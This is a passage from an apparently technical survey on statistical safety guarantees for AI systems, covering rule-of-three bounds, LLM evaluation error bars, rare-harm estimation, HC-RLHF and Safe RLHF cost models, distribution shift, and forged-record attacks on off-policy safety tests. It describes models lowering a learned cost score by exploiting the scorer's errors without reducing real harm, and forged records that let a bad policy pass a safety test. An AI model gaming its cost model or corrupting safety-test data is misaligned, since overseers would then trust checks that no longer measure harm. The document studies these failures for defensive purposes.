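Established software can have the same fault. *Singhing with Confidence* (2021) examined an upper limit in ProUCL, a package for environmental data, that supposedly works for any distribution. With five samples that each have a 20% chance of being 1 and are otherwise 0, the 95% limit covers the true mean only 67% of the time, which is how often at least one of the five samples is 1.

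The guaranteed bounds avoid the problem only because the user supplies the maximum cost. If the user had wrongly given a maximum of 100, Gaffke's bound would have been 0.3, which is below the true average. The user can't learn the right maximum from the sample. A harm of size ten million that occurs once in ten million uses would raise the average by 1, but a test of 1,000 uses would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) makes the general point that a useful upper bound on a mean requires some assumption about the distribution, such as a known maximum.

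### How many clean trials a rare harm takes

If harm occurs at rate p, then n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound after a clean test is the rate at which this probability equals delta. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), so

p ≈ ln(1/delta) / n.

At 95% confidence ln(1/delta) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the *rule of three*. The number of clean trials needed is:

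| Harm rate to rule out | At 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the general formula for early trials of new treatments because researchers may want a confidence level other than 95%.

To rule out a harm rate of one in 10,000, the empirical Bernstein bound would need about 86,000 trials with no harm, while Hoeffding's bound would need about 150 million.

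A system must also be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. At a true failure rate of one in 20,000, half the limit, it gets through 30,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. At one in 100,000, it passes 74% of the time. A developer who allows one failure would need about 47,000 trials.

These figures assume that the evaluator notices every harm. When a drug trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. If reviewers miss half of a chatbot's harmful responses, a test in which they find none bounds the true rate at about 6/n instead of 3/n.

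### What an average hides

Suppose 3% of a chatbot's prompts are in Welsh, and it responds harmfully to 60% of these and to 0.5% of all others. Its average harm rate is about 2.3%, so about 95% of the time it would pass the test with 3,000 prompts, a 5% limit and Hoeffding's bound. The bound is correct, but it applies only to the average harm rate, which is far below the rate for Welsh speakers.

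The direct remedy is to set a limit for each group and release the chatbot only if it passes for every group. As with several constraints, each test can use the full delta. But 3,000 prompts would include only about 90 in Welsh. With 90 prompts, Hoeffding's margin is 12.9 points, so even a chatbot that gave no harmful responses would fail. Under the exact binomial bound, a chatbot would pass only if none of the 90 responses were harmful, and one with a true rate of 1% in Welsh would pass only 40% of the time. The evaluator therefore has to collect extra Welsh prompts.

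Drug safety specialists face the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they can apply the rule of three separately to age groups or to men and women, with n as the number of patients in each group. Such bounds cover only groups that someone thought to define and can identify in the data.

A bound on *tail risk* doesn't require a list of groups. One common measure, conditional value at risk, is the average cost over the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. When every cost is 0 or 1, this measure adds no information beyond the harm rate. If 2% of cases are harmful, they make up 40% of the worst 5%, so the tail risk is 0.4. The measure is more informative when costs vary in severity. A policy that gives everyone a cost of 0.02 has the same average cost as one that gives 2% of people a cost of 1 and everyone else 0, but its tail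 risk is 0.02 instead of 0.4.

An evaluator can bound tail risk with a method that T. W. Anderson published in 1969 for averages. It relies on the fact that, with 95% confidence, the share of the population with costs above any given level exceeds the share in the sample by at most Hoeffding's margin. With 1,000 samples, that margin is 3.87 percentage points, so 3.87% of the population could have the maximum cost even if every observed cost was zero. These people would make up 77% of the worst 5%, so the bound on tail risk is always at least 77% of the maximum. With 100,000 samples, this minimum falls to about 8%. Tail bounds of this kind therefore need far more data than bounds on the average.

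### Error bars for language-model evaluations

Evaluators of language models have only recently begun to report statistical uncertainty routinely. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended calculating it from the central limit theorem, by which the mean of a large sample is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reply that this works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for the small, specialised ones that are becoming common. Some have only tens of questions per task, because experts have to write and check each one.

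They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each, for models with true accuracies from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. If a model got every question right or every question wrong, the central limit theorem interval shrank to a single point.

The drop from 95% to 92.5% is an average over all possible accuracies. Safety evaluations usually measure rates near zero, where the normal interval does much worse. If a model fails on 1% of cases, a 100-question evaluation will have no failures 37% of the time, and the interval will then contain only 0.

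Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact binomial interval too wide. They recommend either the *Wilson interval*, an approximation designed for yes-or-no data, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all accuracies as equally likely. This is sensible advice for reporting a benchmark score, but a safety guarantee has to hold at every possible harm rate, and the Wilson interval's guarantee is only approximate. After 1,000 harmless responses, its one-sided 95% bound is 0.27%, compared with 0.30% for the exact bound. If the true rate is just above 0.27%, the Wilson bound falls below it 6.7% of the time.

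Some questions come in clusters, such as several about one passage of text. Answers within a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, so 100 questions on ten passages give less information than 100 unrelated ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* corrects for this by adding the correlations within clusters to the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the corrected normal intervals were too narrow when there were few questions. They prefer a Bayesian model that estimates how much the clusters differ, though the results then depend on that model being roughly right.

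### Estimating harms too rare to sample directly

If a chatbot answers a million prompts a day, a harmful response with a probability of one in a million would occur about once a day. Ruling out such a rate takes about 3 million trials without a harmful response, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each trial.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first asked models the same 313 harmful questions repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it responded once to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it responded 10,000 times to each.

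To estimate such rates with fewer samples, they make an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activations as it runs. They sample responses from this version and correct for the change with importance weights, as in off-policy evaluation. For example, suppose 1 in 10 responses from the unsafe version is harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 from the original. Out of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful. If each of these has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In their tests, these estimates matched direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

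The method requires access to the model's weights, a reliable automatic judge of harm, and a fixed set of prompts. It gives an estimate, not a guaranteed bound. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original model does produce, most samples will miss it. The estimate will then be too low, and the sample variance will not reveal the error, as in the test of 1,000 clean uses. The comparison with direct sampling also left out questions with no harmful answer in 10,000 responses, where the method would be most useful.

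A precise estimate of how often a model answers one prompt harmfully may be a poor guide to what users will see, because rewording the prompt can change the rate greatly. Angell and colleagues reworded each question 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

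Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how likely the worst prompt is to cause harm when a model receives many more prompts than the evaluators tested. They estimate the probability of harm for each test prompt, fit a curve to the ten riskiest and extend it. They assume that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln(probability) for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing harm, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The factor is then 2/3, and the forecast is about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

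Experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test prompts, was too low 72% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information.

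Jones and colleagues assume that the extreme risks follow the fitted curve and that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that people trying to misuse a model may change their prompts in response to its answers. Developers can use the forecasts as a warning that a model needs more testing, but not as 95% upper bounds, because the forecasts are too low a third of the time.

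## Whether a certified cost score means a safe language model

A confidence bound on average cost limits harm only if the costs measure harm. People would have to read thousands of responses to supply those costs for a chatbot, so developers often train a second model to score the responses instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, which applied the Seldonian design to language models in 2025, uses such a *learned cost model* both to train a chatbot and to test it. Its algorithm, HC-RLHF, is designed to ensure, with high confidence, that the average score this model gives the chatbot stays within a limit.

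### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) starts with a language model that already follows instructions. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The usual reward model, called *Bradley–Terry*, assumes that

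Pr(people prefer A to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score. A lead of one point means that people prefer A about 73% of the time.

A single score mixes helpfulness and safety, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had crowdworkers rank each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and label each response as safe or harmful. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and labels. They then maximised average reward under a limit on average cost, using a penalty whose weight rises whenever average cost exceeds the limit.

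After three rounds of Safe RLHF training, the share of responses that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that a finished model respects the cost limit on new prompts, but HC-RLHF adds such a guarantee.

### How HC-RLHF trains and tests a chatbot

HC-RLHF follows the steps of the basic Seldonian algorithm, with prompts as its data. It trains a candidate to maximise average reward, subject to

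mean cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

The user chooses the limit τ, which is zero or lower. The candidate then responds to each safety prompt, the cost model scores the responses, and the safety test applies Student's t to the scores. HC-RLHF returns either the candidate or No Solution Found.

The term with K makes the training constraint pessimistic, for the same reason that the UMass tutorial doubles its margin: a search tends to find candidates that look safe by luck. K is

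K = 4 × t/√B + 2 × t/√m,

where B is the number of responses in a training batch, m is the number of safety prompts, and t is the multiplier from Student's t for each sample size, about 1.3 when delta is 10%. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment.

With 4,000 safety prompts, the safety test adds only 0.02 standard deviations to the mean. Training adds K standard deviations, where K is about 0.5 if B is the number of responses on all four processors and about 1 if B is the number on a single processor. Training therefore aims for a margin 25 to 50 times as wide as the test requires, so a candidate that meets the training constraint should almost always pass.

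### What the theorem proves

By the theorem, the probability that HC-RLHF returns a model whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ. The theorem assumes that the mean cost on the safety data is normally distributed, so the algorithm is quasi-Seldonian. With 4,000 responses this is a reasonable approximation, unless a few rare responses have enormous costs. An appendix gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires costs with a known range. A Bradley–Terry score can be any number, so a user who wanted an exact bound would first have to cap the scores or convert them to a fixed scale.

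A safety test can guarantee only that the algorithm's output is safe with probability at least 1 − delta, where No Solution Found counts as safe. The last lines of the proof overstate this guarantee by applying it to the candidate itself.

The printed algorithm also compares the bound with zero instead of τ. If τ is −12, it could return a candidate with an average cost of −5. Both errors look like slips in the writing and are easy to correct.

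### What the experiments tested

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained three open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B). To check the error probability, they ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model, with a cost limit of zero and delta set to 10%. Each run used 1,000 training examples resampled from the same data. They then measured each returned model's average cost on a large held-out set, and none exceeded the limit.

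Thirty independent runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 9.5%, which is only just under the promised 10%. The actual runs shared their underlying data, so they are weaker evidence. All 30 candidates also passed the safety test, so the results would have been the same without it.

Another experiment used 72,000 training examples, 4,000 safety examples and one run at each of five limits: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. This suggests that the pessimistic constraint helps, though one run per limit is too few to tell how often. A safety test should reject the two Safe RLHF models that missed their limits, but the paper doesn't report whether its test would have done so.

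The paper also compares the chatbots' responses using a judge that it calls GPT-4 in the main text and identifies in an appendix as the smaller GPT-4o-mini. For Llama-3.2-3B, the results were:

| Question put to the judge | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, on safety-related prompts | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Helpfulness, on 100 test prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% |
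| Harmlessness, on 100 test prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% |

If the two chatbots were equally harmless, a gap as large as the one in the last row would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B gave a similar result, with 49 wins to 33.

These comparisons are the paper's only evidence from a judge other than its own reward and cost models. They don't test the guarantee, because a chatbot can be less harmful than another and still be harmful too often. They are also better evidence about the training constraint than about the safety test. The inflation term acts like a stricter limit, and Safe RLHF might have done equally well with a stricter limit.

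### Why a threshold of zero needs an anchor

The theorem bounds the average of the learned cost C, and HC-RLHF learns C only from comparisons. For each pair in which people judged response A more harmful than response B, the training loss is

−ln σ( C(A) − C(B) ).

Adding a constant b to every cost doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between costs, and (C(A) + b) − (C(B) + b) = C(A) − C(B). The comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies.

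The safety test compares the average cost with a fixed number, so shifting every score by the same amount can change the result. Suppose the upper confidence bound on a chatbot's average cost is +3, so it fails a test with a limit of zero. If we lower every score by 5, the cost model fits the human comparisons exactly as well as before, but the bound falls to −2 and the same chatbot passes.

People also compare only responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would not change the loss. The average over prompts may therefore combine scores with different zero points.

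Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by using the safety labels. Their loss has an extra term for each labelled response with cost C, −ln σ(C) if the response is harmful and −ln σ(−C) if it is safe. They interpret this as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies on the boundary between safe and harmful and has a cost of zero. Shifting the scores now makes the fit worse. For example, lowering a harmful response's cost from 2 to −3 raises its extra term from 0.13 to 3.05. The sign of the cost matched the crowdworkers' label for 96% of test responses in the first round and about 85% in the next two.

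In those two later rounds, Dai and colleagues also added a small penalty on the square of each score. Without the labels, this penalty would put the zero point in the wrong place. If a constant b is added to every score C, the sum of (C + b)² is smallest when b is minus the average score, so zero would correspond to the average response in the training data, however harmful that was.

HC-RLHF drops the label terms, which the paper describes as artificially inflating and deflating the costs, and its appendices give no other way to tie a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. The appendices adopt Safe RLHF's settings unless stated otherwise, which may include the penalty on squared scores. With or without that penalty, an average cost below zero doesn't imply that people would consider most of the responses safe.

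*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, suggests where zero may fall in practice. It trained a cost model with the same plain loss on *BeaverTails*, which HC-RLHF also used. A chatbot that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training had an average cost of about zero, and the cost model scored only 55% of its responses as safe. If HC-RLHF's zero lies in a similar place, a limit of zero requires little more than being no worse than a chatbot without safety training.

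The RAD method requires the new chatbot's cost scores to be lower than those of a reference chatbot, so adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the comparison. But a chatbot could meet this requirement and still cause a lot of harm if the reference was bad enough. RAD also has no safety test with a stated error probability.

Unlimited scores also let very cautious responses to some prompts offset harmful responses to others. If 90% of responses have a cost of −20 and 10% have a cost of +20, the average is −16, which is within even the strictest limit tested with HC-RLHF. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls this offsetting *safety compensation* and replaces the limit on the average with a penalty for every prompt on which the model violates the limit.

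### Whether the cost model has seen the safety prompts

The proof of a safety test assumes that the cost function was fixed before the safety data was drawn. HC-RLHF's prompts and cost model both come from existing preference data, and the paper doesn't say whether the cost model's training data included the safety prompts.

If the cost model was trained on prompts that are also in the safety data, the test may be biased in two ways. The cost model may score responses differently on prompts it has seen, so the average cost on the safety data would be a biased estimate of the average cost on new prompts. The candidate also learns from the cost model, which could pass on information about the safety prompts. Nobody can tell in advance whether these effects would make the chatbot look better or worse. The solution is to split the prompts three ways, with one part for training the reward and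 cost models, one for training the candidate and one for the test.

### How often cost models disagree with people

A cost model with a proper zero point can still be wrong about individual responses. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, compared two cost models with human experts. One came from Safe RLHF. The other was their own, which they trained on 2,500 responses that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. Both scored the responses of two chatbots to 1,000 prompts:

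| Chatbot | Cost model | Responses scored safe | Of these, harmful according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (9%) |
| Safe RLHF | Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 72 (9%) |
| Pandit and colleagues | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (6%) |
| Pandit and colleagues | Pandit and colleagues | 898 | 56 (6%) |

The Safe RLHF cost model flagged as unsafe at least 628 of its own chatbot's responses that the experts considered safe. Pandit and colleagues attribute these false alarms to its sensitivity to particular words. For example, it flagged a response that told a novelist to call a locksmith, since nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, its verdicts were also far from those of the human reviewers, while the new cost model's were close.

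These results are hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' own tests, in which the cost model correctly classified at least about 85% of responses. The difference in prompts may explain the discrepancy, but a misplaced cutoff would also produce many false alarms.

The last column of the table matters more for a safety guarantee. Of the responses that the two cost models accepted, 6% to 9% were harmful. At that rate, a chatbot could get a safe score on every prompt and still break a 5% limit on harmful responses.

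Pandit and colleagues also argue that Safe RLHF's loss is flawed in principle. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so they expect the comparisons to overwhelm the labels and push some safe responses' scores above zero. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, each comparison adds two label terms, so ten comparisons come with 20 label terms. If the labels and rankings are consistent and the model can assign any score to each response, the label terms are strong enough to keep every safe response's score below zero. In practice, the labels are noisy and a network can't assign each score freely, so errors can still occur.

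Training on absolute labels, as Pandit and colleagues do, has a clearer advantage. Their costs estimate the probability that a response is unsafe, so a limit on them has a definite meaning. The costs also run from 0 to 1, so the exact bounds for costs with a known maximum apply. But the guarantee in their title is much weaker than HC-RLHF's. Their theorem describes a perfect solution to the training problem, not the model that training finds, and like HC-RLHF's guarantee, it measures violations with the learned cost.

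### Lower scores without less harm

Held-out prompts protect against a candidate that did well on the training prompts by luck, but not against one that has learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes, because the same cost model scores the safety data and makes the same mistakes there.

Suppose the learned cost is the true harm plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For each prompt, a chatbot picks the response with the lowest learned cost out of 100. On average, its choice has a learned cost 3.5 points lower than a typical response but a true harm only 1.8 points lower, so half the apparent improvement is error. The same would happen on new prompts, so a safety test that uses the learned cost would not reveal the error, however many prompts it included.

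The HC-RLHF paper acknowledges this problem for rewards in an appendix and calls it *overoptimisation*. A model's expected reward can keep rising while its responses get worse. The same can happen with a learned cost, because training pushes the cost down just as it pushes the reward up.

Training against a learned cost can still greatly reduce real harm, as the crowdworkers' labels in Safe RLHF show. But Dai and colleagues retrained their cost model in each round on responses from the latest chatbot, and from the second round they added prompts designed to make the chatbot fail. HC-RLHF trains its cost model once, on an existing data set, so people never correct the cost model's mistakes that a candidate learns to exploit.

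The RAD experiments are a reason to be cautious about the scores. According to the cost model, the best version of RAD gave safe responses to 97% of prompts, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, so it gave less than half as many harmful ones. On HarmBench, a collection of adversarial requests, GPT-4o-mini judged RAD less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of requests and more harmful on 25%, and these figures varied by about seven points between training runs. Most of RAD's advantage therefore disappeared with a new judge and new prompts. RAD may have exploited errors in the cost model, but the change of prompts could also explain the drop.

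### Putting human labels into the safety test

A developer could train with the learned cost but have people label the candidate's responses to the safety prompts. The safety-test proof still applies. If the labels are 0 for safe and 1 for harmful, the limit is then on the rate of harmful responses, and the developer can use the exact binomial bound.

The labels need not be expensive. At one minute per response, labeling 4,000 responses takes about 67 hours. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers earned roughly 7 to 9 dollars an hour, so wages would be between 470 and 610 dollars, or less than 2,000 dollars if three people reviewed each response. Medical or security specialists would cost far more. The developer also has to pay again for every new candidate, because each one produces new responses that need labels.

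Human safety labels are imperfect too, since the Safe RLHF crowdworkers agreed with one another only about two thirds of the time. A guarantee based on such labels would therefore cover the rate at which reviewers call responses harmful, which depends on the reviewers and their instructions.

If labels are scarce, a developer can use an automatic judge on many responses and have people check a random subset:

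estimated harm rate = average judge score on all responses + average of (human label − judge score) on the checked responses.

The second term corrects the judge's average error, so a bad judge makes the estimate noisier but not biased. Suppose the true harm rate is 4%, the judge scores 100,000 responses as 0 or 1, and people check 1,000 of them. The 1,000 human labels alone give a standard error of 0.62 percentage points. If the judge disagrees with people on 2% of responses, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, the standard error falls to 0.45 points. If it disagrees on 4%, the standard error is 0.64 points, slightly worse than without the judge. A judge that is wrong about 14% of the time, as Safe RLHF's later cost models were on their test data, would raise it above 1 point.

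When harm is rare, this correction therefore helps only if the judge is wrong less often than the chatbot is harmful. To turn the estimate into a guarantee, the developer can compute an upper bound for each of the two averages and divide delta between them. People must check responses from the candidate, because the judge's error rate on older responses may not apply to a chatbot that has trained against the judge.

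Another correction uses the judge's error rates:

true harm rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If the judge flags 7% of responses, catches 80% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 4% of safe ones, the true rate of harmful responses is 3.9%. If it wrongly flags only 2% of safe ones, the true rate is 6.4%. A two-point difference in the false-alarm rate, which the developer has to estimate, therefore determines whether the model meets a 5% limit.

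The formula is even less reliable when the judge is barely better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) studies a similar correction, which adjusts correlations for noise by dividing by estimated reliabilities. In an image-classification data set, it produced impossible correlations, with absolute values above 1, for 70 of 100 classes. Li and Ni therefore correct a result only when there is clear evidence that the measurements are reliable, and otherwise leave it uncorrected. A developer could apply the same rule to a judge, and treat a candidate as untested if the judge's reliability is in doubt.

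### Bounding the error of the learned model

A third remedy is to prove a bound on how far the learned scores can be from the true ones and add that bound to the margin. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, take this approach to a related problem, in which a policy must give a protected group a minimum level of welfare. They estimate rewards from comparisons and trace how the uncertainty in those estimates affects the constraint.

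Bounds like this usually assume that the true scores follow a specified formula with unknown parameters, which is hard to check for human judgments about free text. The comparisons also come from an older policy's responses, so they may provide little information about the responses that a new policy is likely to produce.

Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) give a more modest guarantee in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*. With probability at least 1 − delta, their algorithm does not return a policy that is worse than the starting policy under the unobserved true reward. The guarantee requires only preference data. Such data don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, but this doesn't matter here because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is better. They tested the algorithm in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, not on language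 models. For a chatbot, such a guarantee would be useful only if the starting chatbot was already acceptable.

Newer methods differ in how much they rely on a learned cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost as the chatbot generates a response, without changing its weights. A safety test could cover the combined system, but the scores would need an anchor here too. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead computes confidence bounds from people's direct judgments of whether responses are harmless. Its guarantee covers every policy that runs during training, including the experimental ones used to collect feedback.

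## Whether deployment resembles the test

Even perfect human labels measure harm only on the prompts in the test. Every method so far assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, or from one that differs in a known way. Off-policy evaluation can account for a new insulin policy because the developer knows both policies' action probabilities, but it still assumes that patients react to insulin as they did before. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* notes that Seldonian algorithms don't require knowledge of the data distribution. They still assume that the distribution stays the same, and HC-RLHF draws all its prompts from a single distribution.

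Suppose a chatbot responds harmfully to half of all prompts about drug doses and to 1% of other prompts. Questions about doses are rare in the test but common in use:

| Prompts | Share of test | Adds to average harm in test | Share of use | Adds to average harm in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About doses | 1% | 0.5% | 20% | 10% |
| Others | 99% | 1.0% | 80% | 0.8% |
| Total | 100% | 1.5% | 100% | 10.8% |

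With 3,000 test prompts, a 5% limit on the harm rate and Hoeffding's bound, this chatbot would almost always pass the test. In deployment, the same model's harm rate is more than twice that limit.

### How far the average can rise

Let c(x) be the policy's expected cost on prompt x, and let test(x) and use(x) be the probabilities of that prompt in the test and in use. The average cost then rises by

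Σ (use(x) − test(x)) × c(x).

If costs run from 0 to 1, this sum is largest when c(x) is 1 for every prompt that has become more common and 0 for every other prompt. The average can therefore rise by at most the sum of use(x) − test(x) over the prompts that have become more common, which is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions.

In the example, the distance is 19 points if the mix of prompts within each class stays the same. The actual rise is only 9.3 points, because the chatbot handles half the dose questions safely. A team with an upper confidence bound of 3% and a limit of 5% could tolerate any shift of up to 2 points.

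It is hard to know how far apart the test and deployment distributions are. Two large samples of free text may have no prompt in common, so counting prompts can't show the distance. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives similar limits on how much a model's unfairness can grow, for many definitions of fairness and many measures of shift, but the user still has to supply a limit on the shift. Its example uses US census data, where an income classifier trained on a state's 2014 data could become both less accurate and less fair by 2018.

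### A different mix of people

A developer sometimes knows how the mix of people will change in deployment. Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* gives the example of training a model on data from one city and using it in another with different demographics. Giguere and colleagues (2022) extended the Seldonian design to this case in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*.

*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a method that requires each group's share of the new population, either exactly or within an interval. The method then follows the usual Seldonian steps, except that the safety test bounds the model's unfairness in the new population. According to a reproduction study by Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, the main result is that these guarantees do not reduce model performance if there is enough training data.

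Likewise, if the chatbot team knows only that dose questions will make up between 1% and 20% of use, it has to plan for 20%, and at that share the chatbot does not meet the limit. The team could also calculate the largest share at which the chatbot still meets the limit, about 8%, and monitor whether dose questions exceed it in use.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines fairness as stability under such changes. Suppose a model predicts success for 60% of men and 50% of women. Each extra percentage point in the share of men raises the overall rate of predicted success by 0.1 percentage points, so the gap between the groups determines how much the rate changes with the mix. A limit on this change holds over a range of mixes, so the developer doesn't need to know which one will occur.

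Both approaches assume that only the mix of groups changes. If people in a group start to behave differently, for example by asking harder questions about doses, correct group shares don't help.

### Conditions that drift

A patient's sensitivity to insulin can change over months, so a policy that is better today may be worse by the time it runs. If conditions can change in any way at all, past records don't limit future performance. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, therefore assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend. Their algorithm, SPIN, tests a candidate as follows:

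1. For each past record, it uses importance weights to estimate how well the candidate would have done at that time.
2. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends the curve to the date of interest.
3. It measures the uncertainty of the forecast with a *wild bootstrap*, which randomly flips the signs of the deviations from the curve, refits the curve and repeats this many times.
4. It does the same for the current policy, whose future performance is also unknown. It switches only if the lower bound for the candidate is above the upper bound for the current policy, with an error probability of delta/2 for each.

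In a simulated recommender system where users' interests changed with the seasons, Chandak and colleagues compared SPIN with a similar algorithm that ignored the change. With delta at 5%, the two adopted a policy worse than the original one at these rates:

| Speed of change | SPIN | Algorithm that ignores change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% |
| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% |
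| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% |

The algorithm that ignored change did worst when change was slow, because its margins of error stayed narrow even though its conclusions were wrong. Under fast change, its estimates varied so much that it rarely reached the confidence needed to switch policies. Developers therefore can't assume that gradual change is safe to ignore.

SPIN slightly exceeded its 5% target at the two higher speeds. Its intervals are exact only in the limit of infinite data, and like Daedalus2 it reuses test data in later rounds. It also assumes that the policy's own actions don't cause the change and that performance never jumps. A broken sensor or a sudden wave of new users would violate the second assumption and void the guarantee.

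### New tasks

A robot trained in some homes has to work in others. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas et al., 2021) treats each task as a random draw from a distribution of tasks. Its main result is a set of Seldonian algorithms whose policies are, with high probability, safe on new tasks from that distribution.

The number of tasks matters much more than the number of trials. If a team runs a robot 1,000 times in each of 50 homes, Hoeffding's margin would be about half a percentage point if all 50,000 trials were independent. But trials in the same home aren't independent draws from the distribution of homes. With 50 independent homes, the margin is 17 percentage points, however often the robot runs in each.

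Repeated trials show more precisely how the robot performs in each home. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidence bound for each task with a second bound for generalizing from the sampled tasks to new ones. The combined bound accounts for the limited number of both trials and tasks, but the new tasks still have to come from the same distribution as the sampled ones.

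### Corrupted records

Faulty or forged records can also make the test unrepresentative. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) asked how many false records it takes for a bad policy to pass an off-policy safety test. Their attacker can add forged records but can't alter genuine ones. The most effective attack is to add copies of a record with the highest possible return and the largest possible importance weight.

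The experiments started with 1,500 genuine records from each of two simulations, a small grid world and diabetes treatment. In both, the new policy was clearly worse than the old one. Forty-nine forged records, or 3.2% of the total, were enough for the new policy to pass the test with ordinary importance sampling and Hoeffding's bound, and one was enough with weighted importance sampling.

The number 49 follows from the formula for the bound. When the largest possible weight W is huge, genuine records hardly affect the result. If k of the N records are forged, they raise the estimate by about W × k/N, while the margin is W × √(ln(1/delta)/(2N)). W cancels, so the bad policy passes once

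k/N > √( ln(1/delta) / (2N) ).

For 1,500 genuine records and delta = 0.05, this first happens at k = 49. With more data, the attacker needs to forge a smaller share of the records. For 100,000 genuine records, about 390 forgeries would be enough, or 0.4% of the records.

Weighted importance sampling is more fragile in this example because a single forged record with an enormous weight makes up nearly all of the total and pulls the estimate close to 1. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* uses this estimator only to search for a candidate policy, so a forged record could lead to a poor choice of candidate but would not affect the safety test through this estimator.

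The corruption can be accidental. Ozisik and Thomas point out that 49 records could be one morning's data from an insulin pump with the wrong settings.

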